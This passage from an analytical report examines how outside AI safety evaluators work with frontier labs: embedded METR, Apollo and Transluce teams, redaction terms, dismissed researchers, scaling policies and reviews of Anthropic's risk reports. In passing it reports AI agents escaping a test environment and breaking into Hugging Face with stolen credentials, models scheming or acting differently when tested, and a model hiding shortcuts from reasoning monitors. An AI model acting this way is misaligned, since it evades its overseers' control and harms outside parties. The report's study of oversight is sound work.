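A researcher who joins a lab and applies her own method there becomes a practitioner who uses research, not a knowledge broker. Her move may still raise uptake, possibly more than a broker would, because she can do the work herself instead of persuading someone else to. The recruits in Singh and Agrawal's study who cited their own old patents were doing much the same thing.

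She becomes a broker if she also does at least two of the three jobs in Cross and colleagues' definition, and does them for research other than her own. For example, she might help the team that trains the lab's models by reviewing outside work on monitoring and teaching team members to judge such work themselves. Or she might introduce the team's engineers to her former colleagues and help the two groups plan an experiment that the lab's confidentiality rules allow. Managers can encourage this by giving her time for it and letting her stay in contact with outside researchers. If the lab fills her week with its own projects, it still gains a good researcher but will learn little more from the group she left.

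The same applies to people who leave. A former lab employee who assesses models for METR is an evaluator, and one who warns the public is a critic or a whistleblower. Either could also be a broker, for instance by teaching outside researchers which kinds of results a lab can use and introducing them to staff who might use those results. Placement figures show only where people work, so they can't be used to tell brokers from other employees.

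## Embedded evaluators and other liaison arrangements at AI labs

Outside researchers can also work inside a frontier lab as embedded evaluators, who belong to another organisation but have agreed access to assess the lab's models or safety practices. Their contracts set out in advance what they may see and publish, whereas someone who changes jobs has to guess what she may still talk about. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such agreements in autumn 2026. The evaluators' main task is to check the labs, which can conflict with brokering research.

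### Testing a model before release

Until recently, outside groups mostly tested models shortly before public release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside groups tested whether GPT-5 could, among other things, work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers or help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) list the testers of an earlier model, o3, as the American and British government institutes and three private groups: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. They received early versions of the model as well as release candidates.

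METR lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023 in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. It wrote 12 of them in partnership with the developer and the other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without company involvement. Partnership gives evaluators better information, but the company sets conditions. According to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, METR saw GPT-5's full reasoning under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers reviewed the report.

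In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing only the final version of a model is not enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And some models can tell when someone is testing them and may behave differently.

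Apollo gives the example of an incident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026, in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that a test of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its second reason, that someone who sees only the model cannot check who is monitoring it, is hard to dispute.

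Before any team was embedded at a lab, METR had tried two arrangements that went further than testing a finished model. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. In a separate exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

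### Six METR staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, office space and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

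METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic has given up any right to veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in categories defined in advance, which include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic decides what falls into these categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information.

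Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report. That went beyond the categories it had described in October, perhaps because the two sides had agreed the terms separately. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

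METR disclosed this at the top of the report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what they are missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement, a problem Aldrich and Herker described as uncertainty absorption. The problem is worse than usual here because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts might have read it differently.

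Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least a billion dollars in evaluation over five years. Accenture's staff will assess models' alignment, test their safeguards and attack them to find weaknesses. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators.

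### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a different question.

Apollo Research is asking whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. Its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), divides this question into four parts: whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it.

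METR is looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. There is only preliminary agreement on a second METR assessment, which would examine the monitors.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. It set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help monitor and debug training.

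The table compares the main terms, with a dash where there is no reliable information.

| Arrangement | Staff and time | Access | Publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools, much as for Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto, but Anthropic can redact within set categories | None |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information | – |
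| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Own findings, with possible redactions and delays | None |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with selected tests and past transcripts | Own report, with possible redactions and no results on internal-only models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
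| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | Data on the inner workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public | – |

METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But AI companies give it free access to their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. This access is worth money, and a company could withdraw it.

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It may ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and it will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. The two sides intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and the questions they are asking, but concludes that OpenAI has not kept the September promise.

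The limits on conversation matter most for brokering. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

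Under another rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule should keep office rumours out of the reports, but it also excludes an employee's account of a failure if OpenAI won't confirm it and Apollo can't find enough evidence independently.

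### Which way the knowledge flows

The brokers in the health care trials brought research to people who could use it, whereas embedded evaluators mostly bring information from the lab to the public. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands. That is a good reason to let evaluators in, but the company could close that gap completely without using any more outside research than before.

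Some information also goes to people with authority inside the lab. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. This could be valuable even if some people at OpenAI already know about the findings. An engineer may have known for months that a safety test is weak without anyone on the board hearing about it. An evaluator who also reports to the board can bring the problem to someone able to order a change.

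Goodfire's work has a different audience. OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, describes the primary audience as its own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. That puts the findings close to the people who train the models, where the hospital and public health trials suggest a broker should be. These terms don't show whether evaluators' findings have changed what labs do.

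Outside safety researchers get the least from these arrangements. They can read the public reports, and Apollo intends to describe its methods and the questions it could not assess. But Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October that reproducing an evaluation can require access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. She also warned, EconoTimes reports, that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Outside researchers face a further limit with Transluce's pilot, because Transluce cannot publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

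Evaluators do bring some outside knowledge into the labs, mostly their own. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on training meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Apollo and OpenAI also showed that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Each project gave OpenAI a result its staff could use and gave Apollo experience of how the company trains its models. But if a university group has a better way of monitoring models, this arrangement helps it only if Apollo decides to tell OpenAI about the method.

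### The Frontier Model Forum and government institutes

Two other kinds of organisation stand between labs and the outside world without placing a team inside a lab.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum brings together safety staff from its member companies and publishes reports on subjects such as evaluating dangerous capabilities. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. It also helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research.

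The Forum can reach people that an outside researcher cannot, because its members are the companies that would have to act. A vulnerability that one lab discovers can reach a competitor's security team without either company announcing it. But the members also control the Forum, so it has little reason to press them on a finding that would be expensive for all of them. An outsider whose work embarrasses the whole industry would do better to use another channel.

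Government institutes are more independent of the companies. In 2024 the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models and has released free software for running evaluations. It funds outside researchers and supports the International AI Safety Report, a large review of the evidence written mainly for governments. Neither institute can generally force a lab to delay a model, so their influence depends on the labs' cooperation and on what ministers and officials do with the results.

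### Who counts as a broker

The next table classifies the arrangements using Cross and colleagues' rule of two jobs out of three and Gould and Fernandez's five positions. The classification is an interpretation, since none of these organisations describes its work in these terms.

| Arrangement | Broker's jobs | A typical chain | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | None, unless the tester also teaches staff | Tester → lab | None, because nobody is in the middle |
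| METR at Anthropic | Knowledge manager, for the public | Anthropic's staff → METR → the public | Liaison |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Knowledge manager, for the public and the board | OpenAI's staff → Transluce → OpenAI's board committee | Consultant |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Capacity builder, if it teaches staff its methods | Outside researchers → Goodfire → OpenAI's researchers | Representative |
| Frontier Model Forum | Knowledge manager and linkage agent | One lab → the Forum → another lab | Coordinator |
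| UK AI Security Institute | Knowledge manager and linkage agent | A lab → the institute → ministers | Gatekeeper |

The embedded evaluators have the closest contact with the labs, but on their published terms they are not clearly brokers. They mostly report their own findings, like the researcher who promotes only her own, though their job is to look for evidence both for and against the lab's claims. OpenAI's restrictions on conversation also make it hard for them to connect people. An Apollo researcher may realise that an engineer and a university group are working on the same problem, but she could not easily introduce them if OpenAI has not approved the engineer for such contact.

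The Forum and the British institute meet the rule, although the Forum mainly serves its members and the institute mainly serves governments. An outside safety researcher with a useful result still has no one whose main job is to find the right person at a lab, explain the result and bring back objections.

Embedded evaluators could take on knowledge brokering with little extra work. METR's six staff at Anthropic could spend a day a month telling the company's engineers about relevant research by other groups and asking which problems they would like outsiders to study. Anthropic already encourages its staff to talk to the METR staff. It is harder to decide whether people who judge the company should also help it.

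### Judging a lab and helping it

Suppose an evaluator finds that a lab's monitoring system misses a certain kind of sabotage, then spends a month helping engineers redesign it. Six months later she has to report publicly on whether the new system works. Criticising it would mean criticising her own work and embarrassing colleagues she likes. American law bars accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, largely for this reason.

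A second difficulty is trust. An engineer who expects an embedded evaluator to describe their conversation in a public report will probably say less. The evaluator could promise to keep such conversations private, but then she may learn about a serious failure and be unable to report it.

The dispute over METR's independence shows how social ties to a lab can compromise an auditor but help a broker. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check the company. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Accounting rules would probably disqualify an auditor with comparable ties, but a broker would welcome them because people at the lab would already know her and answer her messages.

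Gyges's strongest argument is about authority. Anthropic has compared METR's position to that of resident examiners, whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners work for a government with legal powers over the bank. METR has only the powers Anthropic agreed to give it, and Anthropic could withdraw them. A public quarrel would hurt the company, which gives METR some protection, though much less than a statute would.

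#### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and keep editorial control. A lab should not own them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find.
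2. A lab should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and able to speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should be limited in time and protect only important interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. The company should not be able to retaliate, whether through the courts or by cutting off funding.
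5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees doing comparable work.

The signatories include staff of Transluce and METR, who signed in a personal capacity. They would benefit if labs accepted the conditions, but the conditions would bind them as well.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic clearly meets all five conditions. OpenAI has embedded several organisations and given Transluce a route to the board, but its pilots fail the condition on access. Anthropic comes closer on access, but its arrangement with Accenture is hard to reconcile with the first condition, since Anthropic pays the firm and the two already had a joint business helping Accenture's clients use Claude. Goodfire may have a similar problem. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire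 turned it down.

Even full compliance would not guarantee that the public could check an evaluator's conclusions, because the letter allows redactions to protect intellectual property. Anthropic said its redactions in the November report protected information useful to competitors.

Apollo particularly emphasises what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its own work. This modest demand is a good one because, if Apollo cannot see a dataset, readers can at least learn that its conclusion does not rest on that data. OpenAI has agreed to this, and also agreed not to request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

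#### Can one team do both?

The letter's first condition rules out significant commercial business with the lab, but it does not forbid evaluators from giving advice. The same team can reasonably evaluate and advise under stated rules, because few people can assess a frontier model well and it would be wasteful for one group to find a weakness and another to start from nothto explain it. Health care also treats the two roles as compatible to some extent, and the pharmacists in the EMBRACE trial did both.

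However, those pharmacists were not telling the public whether a home was safe. An audit that serves only to help staff improve can be informal, and it does little harm if the auditor becomes attached to the people she audits. The AI evaluators' reports are supposed to help the public and governments decide how far to trust a company, so even a small loss of independence is a serious problem.

An embedded evaluator should probably diagnose problems but leave engineers to design the fixes. She can show them how a monitoring system failed, give them the transcripts, point them to other people's research and later test whatever they build, but she should not build a fix herself and then certify it. Bank examiners work in roughly this way. They tell a bank what is wrong and require a response, but leave its managers to run it. An evaluator who worked this way could still do two of a broker's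 jobs, passing on other groups' research and introducing people.

If a lab needs help with design, it can ask a different organisation. OpenAI's pilots already resemble this, with Goodfire working mainly for the company's researchers while the other three assess claims for the public. The rules would have to be public to be of much use. At a minimum, an evaluator would need to publish any advice it had given, keep staff who had worked on a system from assessing it, and observe a waiting period before moving between the two kinds of work. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

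### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Lab employees in these arrangements also take risks. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Part of the dispute concerned contact with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. METR published a detailed report in late August.

In a public statement on 9 October, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied dismissing the three researchers over safety concerns or for speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. It did not specify what any of them had shared, or with whom.

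The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote separately that the company had told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR but gave no details, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) also reports their position that working with outside safety groups was part of their roles.

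Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation. The two accounts could also both be partly true. A researcher assigned to talk to an evaluator can still disclose something he had no permission to share, and a company can apply a genuine rule more strictly to people whose views it finds inconvenient.

Whichever account is more accurate, the dismissals probably made other employees more cautious. The three researchers feared this, and wrote that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had weakened a culture of open disagreement about safety. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. Knowledge brokers in health care mostly risked isolation or a stalled career, but an engineer at a frontier lab who misjudges what to tell an evaluator may lose a very well-paid job.

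OpenAI announced its pilots, with their lists of approved employees, five weeks after its statement on the dismissals. The lists restrict what evaluators can learn, and Von Arx is right that they make blind spots harder to discover. But they also give the listed employees some protection, because it is harder to accuse someone of a breach for talking to Apollo if they have written permission. A lab could keep that protection and drop much of the restriction by telling all staff that they may speak to embedded evaluators, listing the few subjects that need permission first, and naming someone who can give a quick answer in doubtful cases.

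## Outside safety work that reached developers, and how it got there

Frontier labs sometimes change their practices after outside safety researchers ask them to. In four cases, there are enough public documents to trace at least part of how an outside idea reached a lab. Almost no one involved held a job as a knowledge broker, and in most cases the lab might have made some of the change anyway.

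### Safeguards tied to measured capabilities

In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that AI companies adopt "responsible scaling policies". Under such a policy, a company states in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for and which protections a model must have once it shows them. If the protections aren't ready, the company is supposed to stop until they are.

METR's list of publications, *Updates*, dates the proposal to 26 September. Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier and credited the evaluators with the framework that inspired it. So the evaluators carried out the first phase of the Knowledge-to-Action cycle by defining a problem and offering a way to address it. They also brought the idea to Anthropic themselves, and Anthropic then adapted it to its own models.

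Governments and competitors spread the idea further. OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers voluntarily committed to publish similar documents, and by February 2025 METR had listed policies from at least eight companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it cited Anthropic's and Meta's documents to justify some of its principles, according to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025).

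Uptake requires a change in practice as well as a published policy. The clearest change came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the capability level at which its policy required them.

Keeping the policies strong has been harder. Coggins and colleagues compared OpenAI's 2025 framework with a catalogue of 24 types of AI risk. The framework prioritizes evaluating only three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also lets the chief executive reject the advice of the company's safety advisory group, subject to oversight by a board committee. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework does not require any of the evaluations it requests. This is a strict test, since a company can hardly bind itself with a document it wrote.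 But it identifies a real weakness in the original idea, which relied on companies to enforce their own limits.

Anthropic has revised its policy too. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Thresholds need updating as people learn more about the risks, but a company that can change a threshold while its models approach it is only loosely bound by it.

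Labs would probably have published some kind of safety policy without the evaluators, because the British government asked leading companies for theirs before its AI summit in November 2023. The evaluators' influence is easier to see in the form the policies took. Anthropic's acknowledgement is good evidence of that influence, but government pressure and imitation of competitors explain at least as well why other companies later adopted the idea.

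### Training models not to scheme

In a study published in September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether training could stop models from scheming. Nobody can observe a model's hidden goals directly, so they measured covert actions, in which a model secretly breaks a rule, withholds important information or deliberately does badly on a test.

OpenAI had already developed a method called deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall written principles and reason about them before it acts. For this study, the researchers wrote principles against covert action and trained experimental versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to follow them. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training material, covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of cases for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

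Both are reductions of about thirtyfold, but they probably overstate the improvement. After training, the models more often wrote that someone was testing them, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. Part of the fall may therefore have come from the models behaving better when they suspected a test. A few serious failures remained.

OpenAI's staff helped produce the finding, so no one had to bring it to the company. Apollo contributed its experience in testing for scheming, and OpenAI contributed a training method and access to its models. The project covered several phases of the cycle at once, from defining the problem to evaluating an intervention.

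It is much less clear whether OpenAI used the result. There is no obvious public sign that the company adopted this training for the models it releases, so the study is a successful experiment but not a demonstrated case of uptake. Apollo can see some training data in its current pilot at OpenAI, and its reports may help answer the question.

OpenAI would probably have worked on deception without Apollo. It had published deliberative alignment in 2024 and had trained GPT-5, released a month before the study, to admit more often when it could not complete a task. It would have been less likely to build the same tests or publish results on scheming in this form, since Apollo specialised in the subject.

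### Keeping models' written reasoning legible

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can read it and may notice a plan to cheat or cause harm. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) asked developers not to lose this ability to monitor models by accident.

They give two reasons why the text is informative. On sufficiently hard tasks, current models need the text as working memory, so at least some of the reasoning has to appear in it. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning from habit. Developers could weaken either, for instance by adopting a new design that lets models do long reasoning without text, or by rewarding or penalising what a model writes, because the model may learn to leave something out of its written reasoning while still doing it.

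The paper recommends that developers create standard measures of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train or release a model. It does not recommend that developers always avoid training on the reasoning, because the safety gains from some such training might outweigh the loss of legibility.

The two lead authors worked outside the labs, Tomek Korbak at Britain's AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni at Apollo. But 22 of the 41 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Senior people at all three companies had helped write the paper, so it reached them before it was published. Korbak, Balesni and a third author, Jasmine Wang, later joined OpenAI and were the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026.

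*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) followed up on the first recommendation three months later with an easy-to-run method. A capable language model reads another model's reasoning and scores its legibility (whether a person could follow it) and its coverage (whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer). This is a usable tool at the narrow end of the Knowledge-to-Action funnel, but its existence does not show that anyone consulted its scores before releasing a model.

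Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) gives better evidence about practice, though it comes from the company itself. Google explains that it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and illustrates why with an accident in one training run, when a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 per cent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working much better than it was.

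Google's practice matches the paper's advice, but the paper may not have caused it. Eleven of its authors worked at Google DeepMind, so Google's staff already held this view. OpenAI researchers had published experiments in March 2025 showing the danger of penalising a model's reasoning, and the paper cites them. The paper's main contribution was probably to unite people from competing companies behind advice that many of them already accepted.

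The authors' agreement did not ensure that their employers followed the advice. Five authors worked at Anthropic, yet the company had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure "Quite a Lot", according to Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), whose post *Anthropic Risk Report* lists practices disclosed in the company's August 2026 report.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's scaling policy also led to the best-documented exchange between a lab and an outside group. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the risk that the company's models would autonomously take harmful actions that contributed to a catastrophe, and judged it very low but not negligible. They wrote the report as practice for obligations that the policy might impose later. METR reviewed the report and several of its successors.

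The first review took about two months. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an earlier draft raised 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version raised nine minor and three significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so at least 11 of the original 23 were absent from the published version. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low.

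One exchange from that review is unusually strong evidence that an outsider made a difference. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not put pressure on what models wrote in their reasoning. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic might have discovered this later by itself, but METR's question almost certainly brought the discovery forward, because Anthropic had just given the opposite answer.

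The review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 was quicker. Anthropic shared a draft on 11 February 2026, and two weeks later METR replied that it had problems, including that its argument about how dangerous goals could arise focused too much on one stage of training. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists two significant and six minor issues that METR dropped because of the revisions. METR also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's claim that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals.

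These counts measure changes to a document, which are weaker evidence than changes in how a lab trains or monitors its models. A lab can resolve an objection by explaining itself better or adding information it already had. Recommendations about future work are a better test because a lab has to do something new to follow them. The table below shows what happened after five of METR's recommendations.

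| Recommendation | When METR made it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Record incidents more thoroughly and share them with reviewers | October 2025 | In 2026 Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for incidents and gathered some for METR |
| Test how well monitoring systems work | October 2025 and March 2026 | A METR employee attacked some of the systems, and the August 2026 report covers evaluations of them |
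| Avoid unnecessary training pressure on written reasoning | October 2025 | Anthropic suggested steps for later models, but the August 2026 report disclosed more exposure |
| Study whether models recognise tests and how this affects their behaviour | October 2025 and March 2026 | The August 2026 report still lists this as a limitation |
| Find better evidence of the limits of models' capabilities | October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026 | Anthropic's best tests of this kind had become too easy by August 2026 |

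Anthropic seems to have acted most clearly on incidents and monitoring, although it began searching for incidents for a different reason, after its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In July 2026 it reported three such incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff gathering material for METR noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

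Having to prepare records for an outsider, METR, was enough to make Anthropic's staff look at them again, and the staff found the fourth incident. METR probably needed no special skill to prompt this. An auditor can have this effect without doing any of a knowledge broker's jobs.

Progress on monitoring was less complete. In March METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10 per cent of use to something closer to all of it. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that examples withheld from the public version of the August report led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

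Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on that internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusions while Anthropic was checking it.

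### The request for better capability tests

METR asked Anthropic three times for better evidence of what its models could not do. This is the clearest case of outside advice that Anthropic did not follow, or at least did not follow in time for its next report.

In October 2025, METR recommended developing tests for models that could complete tasks taking people tens or hundreds of hours. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 a few months later, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. In their final answers, none thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five had originally thought this likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them to do so.

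In May, METR (2026) criticized the survey more strongly, finding that it was too small, that it had too few response options and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) takes into account some revisions Anthropic planned, but still finds the support inadequate.

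By August the problem had become more urgent. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a security specialist, notes that models were scoring too highly on Anthropic's best task-based tests for the tests to show the limits of their ability. Anthropic had also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought the models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

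A missing intermediary cannot explain this failure. METR and Anthropic staff shared a chat channel during the reviews, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about Opus 4.6. The people who wrote Anthropic's report knew about the recommendation.

Poor fit is a partial explanation. METR said in March that it was still feasible to build tests that could establish the limits of current models. But a test made of very long tasks may take months to develop, and may soon be too easy for a new model. METR also made its last request in May, only three months before the August report.

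The effort required probably mattered too. Anthropic could survey 16 colleagues in a few days, whereas a test built from hundred-hour tasks would need skilled people to write them and, ideally, others to complete them for comparison. Most of the objections that Anthropic resolved quickly needed only clearer reasoning or information it already had.

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts was also a large undertaking, which suggests that cost was not the only reason it didn't build the tests. It had a stronger reason to do the search, since its models had broken into other organisations' systems and it had already told the public about three incidents. Weak evidence about capabilities had no comparable consequence. METR criticised the evidence each time but accepted the conclusion, so Anthropic could publish its report without building the tests. Better tests might also have shown that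 a model had crossed a threshold, which could have been inconvenient, but there is no evidence that Anthropic avoided them for this reason.

Lack of incentive, together with cost, therefore seems the most likely explanation, but the public documents are not enough to distinguish these from the difficulty of the task. That autumn, Anthropic gave METR access that let it gather some of the missing evidence itself, though METR reported that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to interpret that evidence.

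This failure matters because reviewers increasingly relied on the limits of the models' capabilities. By October, those limits were the main reason Jurkovic and colleagues considered the risk low, and METR had repeatedly found that part of Anthropic's case poorly supported.

### How little research there is on labs' practice

Studies of the AI industry do not fill the gaps in these cases. The most complete review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), covers 161 empirical studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, of how people in companies try to make AI fair, safe, private or accountable.

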